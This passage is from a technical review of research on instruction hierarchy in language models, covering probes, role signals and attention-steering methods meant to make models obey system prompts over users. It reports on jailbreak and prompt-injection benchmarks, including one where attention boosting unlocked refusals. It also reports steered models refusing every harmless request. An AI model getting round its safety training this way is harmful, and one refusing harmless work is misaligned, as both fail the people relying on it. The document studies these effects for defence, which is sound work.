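The user's instruction therefore made the larger direct contribution in about 93% of the system-user conflicts, which agrees with how rarely this model obeys its system prompt. The figure doesn't show whether heads paid little attention to the system's instruction or attended to it but copied values that had little effect on the first word. The comparison with the majority prompts is also uneven, because the system's instruction is in a separate message, farther from the reply.

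Two sentences can push a word's score in opposite directions without any part of the model comparing them, as "English" and "French" do in the toy example. So the opposite signs that Zeng interprets as conflict detection could occur without it.

The method also examines only the first word, which often identifies a reply's language but seldom its length. The first word can mislead even about language. In one of Zeng's prompts, the system message allowed only English and the user demanded a blog post only in French. The reply began "Je suis désolé" (I'm sorry), explained in French that the model couldn't write the post only in French, and offered one in English. An analysis of "Je" would miss most of the system prompt's effect on that reply.

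### Reading the outcome before the reply

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a vector inside the model contains a particular piece of information. It multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results. Zeng trained probes on the vector at the last position of the prompt to predict whether the reply would obey the system prompt, the user or neither.

The probes' performance rose steeply over the early layers and leveled off around layer 10 of 32. In Llama's template, the prompt ends with the same markers whatever the instructions are, so any information there that distinguishes one prompt from another must have arrived through attention, either directly or through intermediate tokens. Within the first third of the network, attention had therefore delivered enough information to predict the outcome.

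Zeng's scores exaggerate how accurate the probes were. All the probes scored above 0.89 on the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. But Zeng pooled the three classes, and in some sets of prompts one outcome was much more common than the others. If 80% of replies obeyed the user and the rest were evenly divided, a probe that ignored the vector and always output those frequencies would score 0.85.

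Balp-Straffon and colleagues used a stricter comparison for the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, which follows the user in nine out of ten conflicts. They balanced the two outcomes and trained one classifier only on external features of each prompt, such as the type of conflict and the wording. It predicted the winning side with 80% accuracy. Their best probe, trained on the residual stream at layer 26, reached 97%. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the probe wasn't simply memorizing examples. The residual stream therefore contains a clear signal of which side will win.

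It is less certain how early that signal settles. Layer 26 is close to the output, where the vector may already encode the reply's first word, and an opening brace would show that the reply is JSON. The researchers repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B and gpt-oss-20b and reached 95% and 93%, compared with 75% and 77% from outside facts. But those peaks came from the last token of Qwen's reply, when it had finished writing, and the first token of gpt-oss's reply, when it had already started.

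The signal also seems specific to each category of conflict, rather than a general sign that the system prompt will win. Probes trained on one category, such as formatting, predicted outcomes within that category with an accuracy of 68% in Qwen and 65% in gpt-oss. In other categories, their average accuracy was 50% in Qwen, which is chance, and 56% in gpt-oss. Zeng similarly found that the probe direction for system-user conflicts had almost nothing in common with the directions for conflicts between social authorities. The models may represent what they are about to write in each kind of conflict, without a shared representation of whose instruction takes priority.

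Balp-Straffon and colleagues point out that any model that sometimes obeys one side and sometimes the other must carry some trace of the difference. The probes therefore make it unlikely that Llama disobeys because the system's instruction never reaches it, but they don't establish that the model contains a rule for ranking the two instructions. A model may also describe the conflict without resolving it in the system's favor. Gemma 3 27B commented on the contradictory instructions in 34% of its replies, although putting an instruction in the system message barely affected whether the model followed it.

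### Steering the outcome

Researchers can test whether a direction in the residual stream affects behavior by adding a vector along it while the model runs. Zeng tried to give system messages the influence that majority opinion already has. Using the MLP output in layer 12, Zeng subtracted the average activation for system-user prompts from the average for majority-against-minority prompts, then scaled the resulting steering vector and added it at the same layer.

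The effect of steering didn't depend on whether an instruction came from the system prompt or the user. In one test, the system prompt called for fewer than five words and the user asked for at least 30. Stronger steering shortened the answer, in line with the system prompt. When the two instructions were swapped, steering still shortened the answer, which was now what the user had asked for. In another test, the system prompt called for at least ten uses of the word "like" and the user asked for fewer than two. At strength 8, the reply used the word 20 times. With the instructions swapped, the reply used it 339 times in a nearly nonsensical loop.

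Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following in general, regardless of role. The examples support the claim that role doesn't matter better than the claim that instruction following improves. In each pair, the steered replies moved toward the same kind of text, short in one pair and repetitive in the other. A bias toward short or repetitive text would produce the same result, because one of the two instructions always asked for it. A random vector of equal length also shortened the answer in the first word-count test, so some of the effect may come simply from disrupting the model.

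Balp-Straffon and colleagues built their vector from the outcomes of four conflicts between the system prompt and the user: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". For each conflict, they trained a probe at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish replies that followed the system prompt from replies that followed the user. They averaged the four probe directions and added the result to the residual stream with strength $\alpha$. They filtered broken text out of the scores because, in one earlier attempt, the model had appeared to obey the system prompt 28% of the time while 98% of its output consisted of repetition loops.

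| Strength | Replies that followed the system |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% |
| 5 | 39.5% |
| 6 | 45.6% |
| 7 | 53.0% |

At strength 5, the average of the probes gave a rate of 39.5%, compared with between 11% and 26% for single probes. The direction that best separated the outcomes on these four conflicts raised the rate to only 15.6%. A probe can detect a consequence of the decision, and adding that consequence back won't necessarily change the decision.

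Each conflict had two versions, with the system and user instructions swapped between them. Compliance rose above 65% in six of the eight versions and stayed near zero in the other two, one from the JSON conflict and one from the tense conflict. In those two conflicts, the vector may just have pushed the model toward one kind of output, as Zeng's seems to have done. A fixed preference can't explain the list and greeting conflicts, where compliance rose in both versions. In the list conflict, steering made the model write bullets when the system prompt specified bullets and numbers when it specified numbers.

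This is the best evidence in these experiments that Llama's disobedience is partly a failure to use information it already has. The steering didn't directly change attention weights in the first 12 layers, where information from both instructions had already arrived. But it could have changed the queries in later layers, and therefore how much attention the system prompt received there. The test also covered only one model and four conflicts over format and style, and the quality of the replies fell. One steered reply had the required opening "Hello", then a statement that the model couldn't engage in conversation, then a shortened answer. In another, the checker counted the future tense as the present.

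### Does the model register which text is the system prompt?

A model can give the system prompt priority only if it internally distinguishes that prompt from other text. Ordinary conversations are a poor test of this because each role has its own style, so a probe trained on them could recognize questions as user text without detecting the role markers. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) avoided this problem by placing each of 250 passages of ordinary web text between the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were identical in every role, so the probe could learn only how the markers changed the vectors of the words between them.

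For each token, such a role probe gives a probability for every role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the system role "Systemness":

$$\text{Systemness}(j) = P(\text{system} \mid h_j)$$

where $h_j$ is the residual-stream vector at token $j$ in a middle layer.

The probes generalized from web text to real conversations, but they responded to more than the markers. In a short conversation about gardening, gpt-oss-20b's own reasoning had an average reasoning probability of 85%. This was still 83% after the researchers deleted all the markers, and 85% when they enclosed the entire conversation in user markers. The style of the text apparently activates the same direction as the markers do, and more strongly. Across four models, text written by users kept a user probability of 76% to 88% even inside tool markers.

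Position had a similar effect on the system role. Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations, removed the markers, shuffled the turns and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system message, with its proper markers, at token 100. Systemness was close to 100% for unmarked text near the start, then fell almost steadily with position. The system message at token 100 had a Systemness of about 5%, much like the unmarked text just before it. Even when the system message came first, Systemness dropped quickly over its length.

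Wang and colleagues found a comparable shortcut in their fine-tuned Llama 3 model, which favored text near the beginning. To isolate the effect of position, they kept the text the same and changed only the position numbers used by the rotary encoding, so that the key instruction appeared farther from the start. The model gradually stopped treating it as an instruction. They suspect that the mechanism behind attention sinks is responsible, because it makes models very good at marking the first tokens of a text, while training provides far fewer examples of role markers.

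These results suggest a problem that extra attention alone wouldn't solve. If the model no longer represents the later part of a long system prompt as system text, a head that attends to it more will still copy an instruction without its priority over the user's. Systemness is also somewhat related to whether the model obeys the system prompt or the user. On 160 conflicts between the two, the ratio of Systemness to the user probability predicted whether gpt-oss-20b would follow the user with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens alone.

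However, the model uses role markers as well as position. Laddha and colleagues tested the gpt-oss models, including the 20b model that Ye and colleagues studied, with the operator's rule placed last. The models followed the rule in about 88% of decided replies when it was in a real developer message, but in only 54% to 63% when the same text was in a user message with a label. The role markers therefore made a difference of at least 25 points at a late position, where a probe for system text would be expected to find almost nothing. One reason may be that Ye and colleagues inserted a system message, which in gpt-oss contains the model's identity, while operators' rules go in the developer message. Their probes may have missed the representation that matters most for those rules.

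Placing an instruction early doesn't reliably give it authority in other models either. The Qwen 3 models usually followed the later of two messages, and in most conflicts they didn't follow an operator's rule placed at the very beginning. Within a single message, however, all the models favored the first line. The role probes may explain how gpt-oss-20b marks the start of a text, but they don't provide a general rule for which instruction a model will follow.

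### Marking every token with its role

If a few markers are too weak a signal, developers can encode the role in every token's embedding. In the segment embeddings of Wu and colleagues, the model adds a learned vector $u_r$ to the embedding $e_j$ of each token with role $r$. With four roles and vectors of 4,096 entries, as in Llama 3 8B, this adds a negligible 16,384 parameters.

The formula for attention explains why this could help. Ignoring normalization and rotary encoding, the score between a query $q$ and token $j$ in the first layer becomes

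$$\frac{q \cdot W_K e_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{q \cdot W_K u_r}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $W_K$ is the matrix that produces keys. The first term depends on the word, while the second is the same for every token with that role. If a head learned to make the second term 3 points higher for system tokens, it would give the whole system prompt the logit advantage of 3 from the dilution formula, and so about 20 times the weight per token. The role vector also enters the value, so a head could copy an instruction together with its rank. Wu and colleagues didn't examine whether their trained models do either of these things.

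After training on ordinary examples, Llama 2 13B ignored instructions that didn't belong in the data it was given 51% of the time with special separator tokens and 66% with segment embeddings. General quality was about the same. The difference nearly disappeared when the training data included examples of such instructions, with separators alone reaching 99.2% and segment embeddings 99.8%. Segment embeddings still had an advantage on variants that differed from the training examples, at 90% compared with 83%.

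Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, couldn't reproduce the gain from segment embeddings. With the same base model and the same kind of test, ordinary training gave 55% and segment embeddings gave 56%. Their own method rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees and leaves instruction tokens unchanged. It divides each embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair in the same way:

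$$(a, b) \mapsto (-b, a)$$

The rotation puts the initial vector for a word in the data at a right angle to the initial vector for the same word in an instruction. The rotation has no parameters to learn, but the model needs fine-tuning to work with the rotated vectors. In the experiments, the system message contained the instruction and the user message contained the data.

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models on 51,800 harmless examples. They scored each model by placing an unrelated instruction either among its instructions or in the data. A high separation score means that the model followed the unrelated instruction when it was among the instructions and ignored it when it was in the data.

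| Model | Ordinary | Segment embeddings | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% |

The largest gain, 44 points, came from Mistral 7B. But the rate at which that model carried out instructions that appeared in the right place fell from 45% to 25%. The researchers regard this drop as a flaw in the measure, because the model's score on a separate test of general quality rose slightly.

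Their analysis of the models' internal vectors suggests why rotation worked better. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to tell instruction tokens from data tokens, using examples in which the two couldn't be distinguished by wording. With rotation, the probes were perfect from the embedding onward and remained the most accurate in later layers. With segment embeddings, the probes also started at 100% accuracy, but in later layers their accuracy fell to about that of probes on an ordinary model.

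The rotated model's internal vectors also stayed more distinct from the ordinary model's than those of the model with segment embeddings. At the last position of the prompt, their cosine similarity to the ordinary model's vectors (1 means identical directions) never exceeded 0.8, so training had not simply undone the rotation. With segment embeddings, the similarity passed 0.9 by layer 9.

The researchers also found a direction in layer 15 that is active when a token belongs to an instruction. In the ordinary model, this direction was wrongly active on 39% of the tokens of an instruction placed in the data, compared with 15% in the rotated model. To test cause and effect, they gave those tokens unrotated embeddings in the rotated model, which then carried out the misplaced instruction almost twice as often. A clearer role signal can thus change which text a model follows, but the experiment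 doesn't show whether it does so by redirecting attention or by changing the content that attention heads copy.

If role signals fade as they pass through the network, renewing them should help. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2025) adds separate learned role vectors at intermediate layers as well. This reduced the success rate of one class of automated attacks by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2 compared with earlier methods, without significantly reducing quality.

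A model that can perfectly distinguish the system prompt from the user's text may still disobey the system prompt, because it may not have learned that the system prompt takes priority. Zverev and colleagues also ran four tests in which the user's text tries to make the model break a system rule. Rotation lowered the average failure rate by 8.6, 9.4 and 2.7 points in three of them and had no effect in the fourth. The rotated models still broke the rule 37% to 72% of the time, depending on the test. Their training had taught them where instructions normally appear, but it contained no examples of users who contradict the system prompt.

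### A gap in the position numbers

Training on contradictions can also make a model less sensitive to who is speaking. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modeled on the instruction hierarchy, with system prompts that required the model to refuse certain requests. They then added a sentence lifting the restriction to either the user's message or the system prompt. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt, even though a system prompt is allowed to lift its own restriction. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 100% and 74%. The model seems to have learned to disregard sentences that lift a restriction, whether they come from the user or the system.

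To strengthen the role signal, Wang and colleagues changed the position numbers that the rotary encoding receives. If the last system token is at position $k$, the first user token normally gets $k + 1$. In their method, position-enhanced fine-tuning, it gets

$$k + 1 + d$$

with a gap $d$ of 256 or 512. The order of the tokens within each message stays the same, and no text fills the gap.

Rotary encoding lets attention heads use this gap as a signal through their queries and keys. A pair of dimensions that rotates by $\pi/512$ radians per token makes half a turn over 512 tokens. In a short prompt, a head that relies on that pair can therefore give opposite scores to similar words on the two sides of the gap. If the reply's position numbers continue from the user's, the gap also increases the system prompt's distance from the reply. If distance alone weakened instructions, the model would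 be expected to obey the system prompt less.

The researchers compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same set of about 2,300 harmless examples. The test messages came from Gandalf and TensorTrust, online games in which players try to get around a system prompt's rules. The table shows how often each model followed the rules.

| Test | Llama 3 8B, ordinary | Llama 3 8B, gap | Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | Gemma 2 9B, gap |
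|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

Training the embeddings of the header markers as well helped much less, raising Llama's score on the extraction test only from 33% to 35%. The gap did little harm to ordinary use, lowering Llama's accuracy on harmless password checks from 98% to between 96% and 97%.

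Better training data had a larger effect than the gap in position numbers. When Wang and colleagues kept the position numbers normal and added examples with the contents of the system and user messages swapped, Llama's extraction score rose from 33% to 96% and its hijacking score from 33% to 72%. Combining these examples with the gap improved the results further, especially when harmless sentences came before the key instruction.

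This fine-tuning changed only the query and key matrices, except in one version that also trained marker embeddings. The value and output matrices and the MLPs stayed fixed. Changing where heads attend was therefore enough to raise Llama's score on the extraction test from 4% to 96%. No other result here ties obedience so closely to attention. But Wang and colleagues didn't report any attention weights. The heads may have learned to attend more to the system prompt, less to the user's demands, or to different words within each message, and only the first would necessarily raise the system share.

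## Does raising attention to the system prompt make a model obey it?

Measuring that attention and obedience fall together doesn't establish that one causes the other. Attention steering comes closer to a causal test. Researchers change the attention weights while the model runs, without changing its trained parameters, and check whether the replies change. If a model disobeys because it gives the system prompt too little attention, adding attention should make it obey.

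Raising attention to an instruction often helps a model follow it when nothing contradicts it. Results are mixed when the system prompt and the user conflict. In one test on five models, boosting attention to the whole system prompt had almost no effect. Obedience rose steeply in another test, where the software marked the exact phrases in conflict, boosted attention to the system prompt's phrases, and reduced attention to the user's.

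### Multiplying weights and adding to scores

Some steering methods multiply the attention weights on chosen tokens by a factor $m$, then rescale all the weights so that they sum to one again. Others add a bonus $B$ to the tokens' scores before the softmax. Zeng and colleagues point out that the two are mathematically equivalent. The softmax exponentiates every score, and

$$e^{s + \ln m} = m\,e^{s}$$

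so multiplying by $m$ is the same as adding $B = \ln m$.

The five-token example with "Speak English" and "Use French" shows this for $m$ = 3, which corresponds to a bonus of 1.10 on the two system tokens:

| Token | Original weight | System weights × 3 | Rescaled | Score with bonus | Exponential | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.10 | 3 | 0.15 |
| English | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 2.49 | 12 | 0.60 |
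| Use | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| French | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.10 | 3 | 0.15 |
| assistant marker | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |

Both routes raise the system share from 0.5 to 0.75. In general, a share of $\pi$ becomes

$$\pi' = \frac{m\pi}{m\pi + 1 - \pi}$$

and the prompt's logit advantage in the dilution formula rises by $\ln m$. The boost also changes what the head contributes. "English" now adds 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 toward "I", and "French" adds 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 toward "Je". Before the boost, the head favored "Je" by 0.2. Now it favors "I" by 0.3.

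### Five steering rules

PASTA, which Qingru Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, multiplies the attention weight of everything outside the chosen text by a small number, usually 0.01, but only in selected heads. After rescaling, this is the same as multiplying the chosen text's weight by 100, or adding 4.6 to its attention scores. To choose the heads, PASTA first steers each one separately on a set of examples, which can take thousands of runs for each model and task.

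GUIDE, a simpler method from *Pay Attention to What Matters* (Silva, de Domenico and colleagues, 2024), lets users put tags around important text and adds a fixed bonus to the attention scores of the tokens inside. A bonus of 2 multiplies each token's weight by about 7.4 before rescaling.

Split-softmax, the method of Li and colleagues, was designed for long conversations and makes its correction larger as the system share falls. It replaces the share $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1:

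$$\alpha'_{t,j} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,\alpha_{t,j} & \text{for system tokens} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_{t,j} & \text{for all others} \end{cases}$$

A smaller $k$ gives a stronger boost, and $k$ = 1 changes nothing. Within each group, the tokens keep their relative weights.

Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, set a minimum share instead. Their method, SpotLight, leaves a head alone if the chosen text already gets the target share $\pi^*$. Otherwise it adds

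$$B = \ln\frac{\pi^*}{\pi}$$

to the scores of that text. The result falls slightly short of the target, because the rescaling takes some of the increase back. The new share is $\pi^*/(\pi^* + 1 - \pi)$, which always lies between $\pi^*/(1+\pi^*)$ and $\pi^*$. For a target of 10%, that means between 9.1% and 10%.

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) presents InstABoost, which adds the same constant bonus in every head and layer. The formula is the same as GUIDE's, but the paper also gives a theory of when such a bonus should work.

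The formulas give these new shares for heads that start with 1%, 10% or 50% of their attention on the chosen text:

| Method and setting | From 1% | From 10% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA, factor 0.01 on other text | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| GUIDE, bonus of 2 | 7% | 45% | 88% |
| Split-softmax, k = 0.5 | 10% | 32% | 71% |
| SpotLight, target of 10% | 9% | 10% | 50% |
| InstABoost, multiplier of 19 | 16% | 68% | 95% |

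Two methods that both raise attention can have very different effects on the same head. PASTA makes a selected head attend to little besides the emphasized text, while SpotLight at this setting affects only heads that were nearly ignoring that text.

### Instructions that nothing contradicts

Silva and colleagues gave Mistral 7B the instruction "Summarize in French" followed by an English text. The model wrote 29.4% of its summaries in French without steering, and 60.4% with an attention bonus of 2. Writing the instruction in capitals or putting "Important:" in front of it made little difference. Fine-tuning the model on the task did worse than the bonus until it had used about a million tokens of training data.

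Artificially increasing the model's attention to the instruction roughly doubled obedience, but natural differences in attention between prompts only weakly predicted whether a summary would be in French. The AUC for that prediction was 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

Relays may explain part of this gap. Silva and colleagues devised a measure called Influence, which starts at 1 for instruction tokens and 0 for all others. At each layer, every position takes on a mixture of the values at the positions it attends to. The measure also accounts for the size of the vector already in the residual stream, which is typically about 100 times longer than what an attention block adds to it. Influence predicted French summaries with an AUC of 0.74, though some of that may reflect text length, since longer texts lower both Influence and obedience. For finding a fact and writing JSON, its AUC was only 0.62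 and 0.63.

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using a target of 10% in every test. On prompts with one to three checkable instructions, such as a minimum length, the share of replies that followed all of them rose by 5 to 11 points. With PASTA, the change ranged from a 3-point loss to a 3-point gain. Over conversations with five successive questions, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% without steering and 9.3% with it. The dilution account predicts this result, although steering also raised accuracy on short prompts, where dilution is mild.

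The benefit extends beyond instructions. Marking the facts needed to answer a question raised the share of questions Llama 3.1 8B answered exactly right from 54% to 59%. SpotLight didn't improve results on requirements such as being helpful or supportive, which are harder to tie to particular words.

### When a constant boost should help

The theory behind InstABoost treats a transformer layer as a system that applies if-then rules. At each step the model holds a set of facts, and a rule applies if its condition is among them. Attention spreads evenly over the rules that apply, and the layer adds their conclusions to the facts. Some rules come from the instruction and others from the rest of the context.

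Suppose that $r$ instruction rules and $c$ competing rules apply. With a bonus $B$ on the instruction, each instruction rule gets a weight of

$$\frac{e^B}{r e^B + c}$$

and each competing rule gets $1/(re^B + c)$. To override the instruction, the competing text must now push harder than before by a factor of about

$$\frac{r e^B + c}{r + c}$$

If two instruction rules and eight competing rules each get 10% of the attention, a bonus that multiplies the instruction rules' weights by 5 raises each instruction rule's share to 28% and lowers each competing rule's to 5.6%. The competing text must then be 1.8 times as strong to have the same effect as before. With eight instruction rules and two competing ones, it would have to be 4.2 times as strong.

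If no instruction rule applies, $r$ is zero and the factor is 1, so the boost has no effect. In this theory, extra attention can only strengthen a rule that the model already treats as relevant. It can also do harm, because the user's question and the details needed to answer it count as competing rules, and the model stops using them if their weight falls too low.

Guardieiro and colleagues tested this on a small model trained to solve logic puzzles, using attacks that repeat a misleading text until the model breaks a rule. For two of the three kinds of attack, a larger bonus meant that the text had to be repeated more times before the attack worked. Without an attack, the bonus lowered accuracy only from 99.6% to 99.3%. The puzzles consist of simple if-then rules, so the test shows that the theory holds when its assumptions are roughly met. An instruction such as "Be concise unless the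 user seems upset" is harder to express as a simple if-then rule.

They then compared the methods on 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B. The table gives average success rates for five groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Instruction alone | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking on an AI persona | 86% | 89% | 79% | 93% |
| Expressing an emotion | 69% | 82% | 93% | 88% |
| Answering questions | 63% | 56% | 58% | 63% |
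| Avoiding toxic text | 64% | 58% | 58% | 62% |
| Jailbreaking | 0% | 0% | 3% | 59% |

InstABoost was the most dependable of the three, but on questions and toxicity it did no better than the instruction alone. Success at jailbreaking means the model answered requests it normally refuses, so a method that strengthens a developer's rule also strengthens an instruction to drop the model's safety training. Adding a random vector to the model's internal state jailbroke it even more often, 83% of the time. Refusals may be easy to disrupt, in which case the 59% success rate is weak evidence about attention.

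### Split-softmax and its retest

Li and colleagues tested split-softmax on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with 20 pairs of system prompts, again in eight-round conversations. They compared it with repeating the system prompt before some of the user's messages, and with classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions.

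All three methods lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax kept the model at least as faithful to its prompt as the other two methods did. It did best in the early rounds, but repetition did better in the late ones. This fits poorly with the attention-decay account, because split-softmax corrects most strongly when the system prompt's share of attention is low, so it should help most at the end of a conversation.

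Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, used split-softmax as a baseline for their own training method and tested it on 200 pairs of system prompts and user messages. Half of the pairs contained a conflict. In one, the system prompt described a tutor that must respond only with questions, and the student asked for the eight parts of speech. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for system compliance without regard to the user's request, and separately for how well it served the user. These are the results for the conflicting pairs:

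| Model | Compliance, unsteered | Compliance, split-softmax | User score, unsteered | User score, split-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Gains of 0.01 are negligible, since the paper gives ±0.04 as an example margin of error. Compliance fell on Phi-3. When other language models scored Qwen3-1.7B's replies to all 200 pairs, Claude's scores barely changed (0.301 before and 0.299 after) and Qwen-Plus's fell from 0.399 to 0.368. GPT-4o's scores rose from 0.531 to 0.583, but both of its split-softmax figures match the main judge's to three decimals, which looks like a copying error.

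Split-softmax helped against drift but may have done little here because the prompts contained no long conversation, so there may have been no shortage of attention to correct. Chen and colleagues found that just before replying, Qwen3-1.7B gave the system prompt 82% of its attention in the heads that reach furthest back. Even a strong setting of $k$ = 0.5 would raise that only to 91%. Some of this attention probably goes to a sink at the start of the prompt, which split-softmax would boost along with the rest of the prompt.

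Split-softmax also raises attention to the whole system prompt evenly. If a prompt has 500 tokens and the rule that the user contradicts has 10, the other 490 get the same boost. Attention to all later text falls, so the user's demand loses attention only along with the information needed to answer.

### Scaling the content instead of the weights

Zeng and colleagues targeted the conflicting phrases themselves and changed what the heads copy from them. Their method, V-Steer, works in four steps:

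1. The model reads the prompt once and stores the keys and values as usual.
2. Direct logit attribution gives each instruction's contribution, head by head, to the first word the model is about to write.
3. The software selects the heads in which the user's phrase contributes more than the system's.
4. In those heads, it multiplies the stored values of the system's phrase by 3.5 and those of the user's phrase by 0.25.

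The model then writes its reply from the edited cache. When several heads share one set of values, selecting any one of them applies the edit to all of them. Because the edit comes after the model has read the prompt, it doesn't change the information from either instruction that is already stored in later prompt tokens. It mainly affects what the model reads directly from the instructions as it replies, not what reaches the reply through those later tokens.

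In the five-token example, "English" would contribute 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4 toward "I", and "French" 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 toward "Je". The head would now favor "I" by 1.25. Applying the same factors to the attention weights would give 0.64, because the rescaling divides everything by 1.95. Within a head, the two methods produce outputs that point in the same direction and differ only in length:

$$\sum_j \alpha_j (m_j v_j) = Z \sum_j \frac{m_j \alpha_j}{Z} v_j, \qquad Z = \sum_j m_j \alpha_j$$

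The difference matters most for a head that attends almost entirely to the user's demand. V-Steer reduces the output of such a head, while attention steering has to shift weight from the demand to other tokens, whether or not they are relevant.

When instructions conflicted over simple matters such as length or language, Llama 3.1 8B in one setting obeyed the system prompt 6.8% of the time without V-Steer and 83.5% with it. Across four ways of wording the prompts, V-Steer raised obedience from 7–11% to 79–86% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 9–10% to 70–76% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 4–18% to 75–92% for Llama 3.1 70B. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message never raised obedience above 32% for any of the three models.

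Results on IHEval, a broader benchmark, were more uneven. The table shows scores for Llama 3.1 8B when instructions conflict. The reminder is a paragraph in the prompt that explains the instruction hierarchy.

| Type of conflict | Unsteered | Reminder | V-Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting rules, one turn | 14.5 | 16.0 | 77.1 | 72.6 |
| Formatting rules, several turns | 20.1 | 18.0 | 64.5 | 62.9 |
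| Classifying a text | 0.1 | 8.4 | 34.1 | 99.2 |
| Resisting a hijacking attempt | 19.2 | 32.3 | 58.7 | 65.9 |
| Keeping the system prompt secret | 11.3 | 21.2 | 19.4 | 42.4 |
| Ignoring instructions in tool output | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| Average of all nine categories | 11.3 | 14.4 | 38.3 | 47.6 |

V-Steer worked best when the system prompt contained a short rule about the form of the reply. It helped little with keeping secrets, perhaps because the model has to withhold something rather than produce it, and it didn't help with instructions hidden in tool output. In classification, the reminder alone barely helped, but combining it with V-Steer raised the score from 34% to 99%.

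Zeng and colleagues also tested attention steering on the simple conflicts, with the same tuning effort. Models obeyed the system prompt 58% to 79% of the time, less than with V-Steer in every setting but far more than without steering. This is the clearest evidence that raising attention can make a model follow the system prompt when the user contradicts it. Unlike split-softmax, attention steering boosted only the words of the rule and also reduced attention to the user's contradictory words.

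### Which heads matter

Zeng and colleagues applied the same edits to different sets of heads in Llama 3.1 8B to test whether the choice of heads matters. They also counted replies that collapsed into repetition.

| Heads edited | Obeyed the system prompt | Collapsed replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | – |
| Heads that favor the user's phrase | 83.5% | 0.02% |
| All heads | 83.9% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 58.6% | 0.35% |
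| All except those that favor the user's phrase | 5.4% | 0.38% |

Strengthening the system prompt's rule in the wrong attention heads had no effect. The average share of attention on the system prompt could therefore rise without changing behavior, if the rise happened in heads that don't affect the outcome. Editing all heads worked as well as editing only the right ones, but replies collapsed 14 times as often, though collapse was still rare.

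V-Steer prioritizes whatever text it is set to favor, regardless of the source's rank. In another test, a single user message contained conflicting instructions from a CEO and an intern, and the researchers set V-Steer to favor the intern's. Llama 3.1 8B then followed the CEO's instruction 15% of the time instead of 42%.

### What steering costs

The main practical difficulty is marking which text to boost or weaken. For the simple conflicts, the software located each rule by matching known phrases, and for IHEval it used labels supplied with the benchmark, but a real system prompt has no such labels. Zeng and colleagues tried marking the entire system message for boosting and the entire user message for weakening. On the simple conflicts, this mostly worked as well as exact marking. On IHEval tasks in which the user's message contains a text to process, Llama scored 40% with exact marking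 but only 10% with whole-message marking, the same as without steering. An automatic method that looked for the two phrases in the heads' attention patterns did worse on the simple conflicts, with 34% obedience compared with 83% for whole-message marking.

Weakening the user's whole message also makes the model worse at its job:

| Factor on the user's values | Obeyed the system prompt | MMLU score |
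|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.8% | 66.1 |
| 1 (system message boosted only) | 42.5% | 64.2 |
| 0.75 | 60.6% | 64.2 |
| 0.25 | 82.9% | 57.6 |

Boosting the system message accounts for less than half of the total improvement here, and the rest comes from weakening the user's message. On IHEval, however, the strength of the boost mattered more than that of the weakening. V-Steer lowered Llama's scores on the two safety categories by about 8 points even when the user's message agreed with the system prompt.

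Too much attention to an instruction can make a model talk about the instruction instead of answering the question. Guardieiro and colleagues give an example in which a model was told to sound sad and asked how to define art. With SpotLight's target at 40%, the model wrote that it felt deep sadness as it answered, but never discussed art. Xiang's small models also discussed their French-only rule more often when their attention was boosted. In a test by Venkateswaran and Contractor, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were told to refuse harmful requests, and with PASTA they refused every harmless one.

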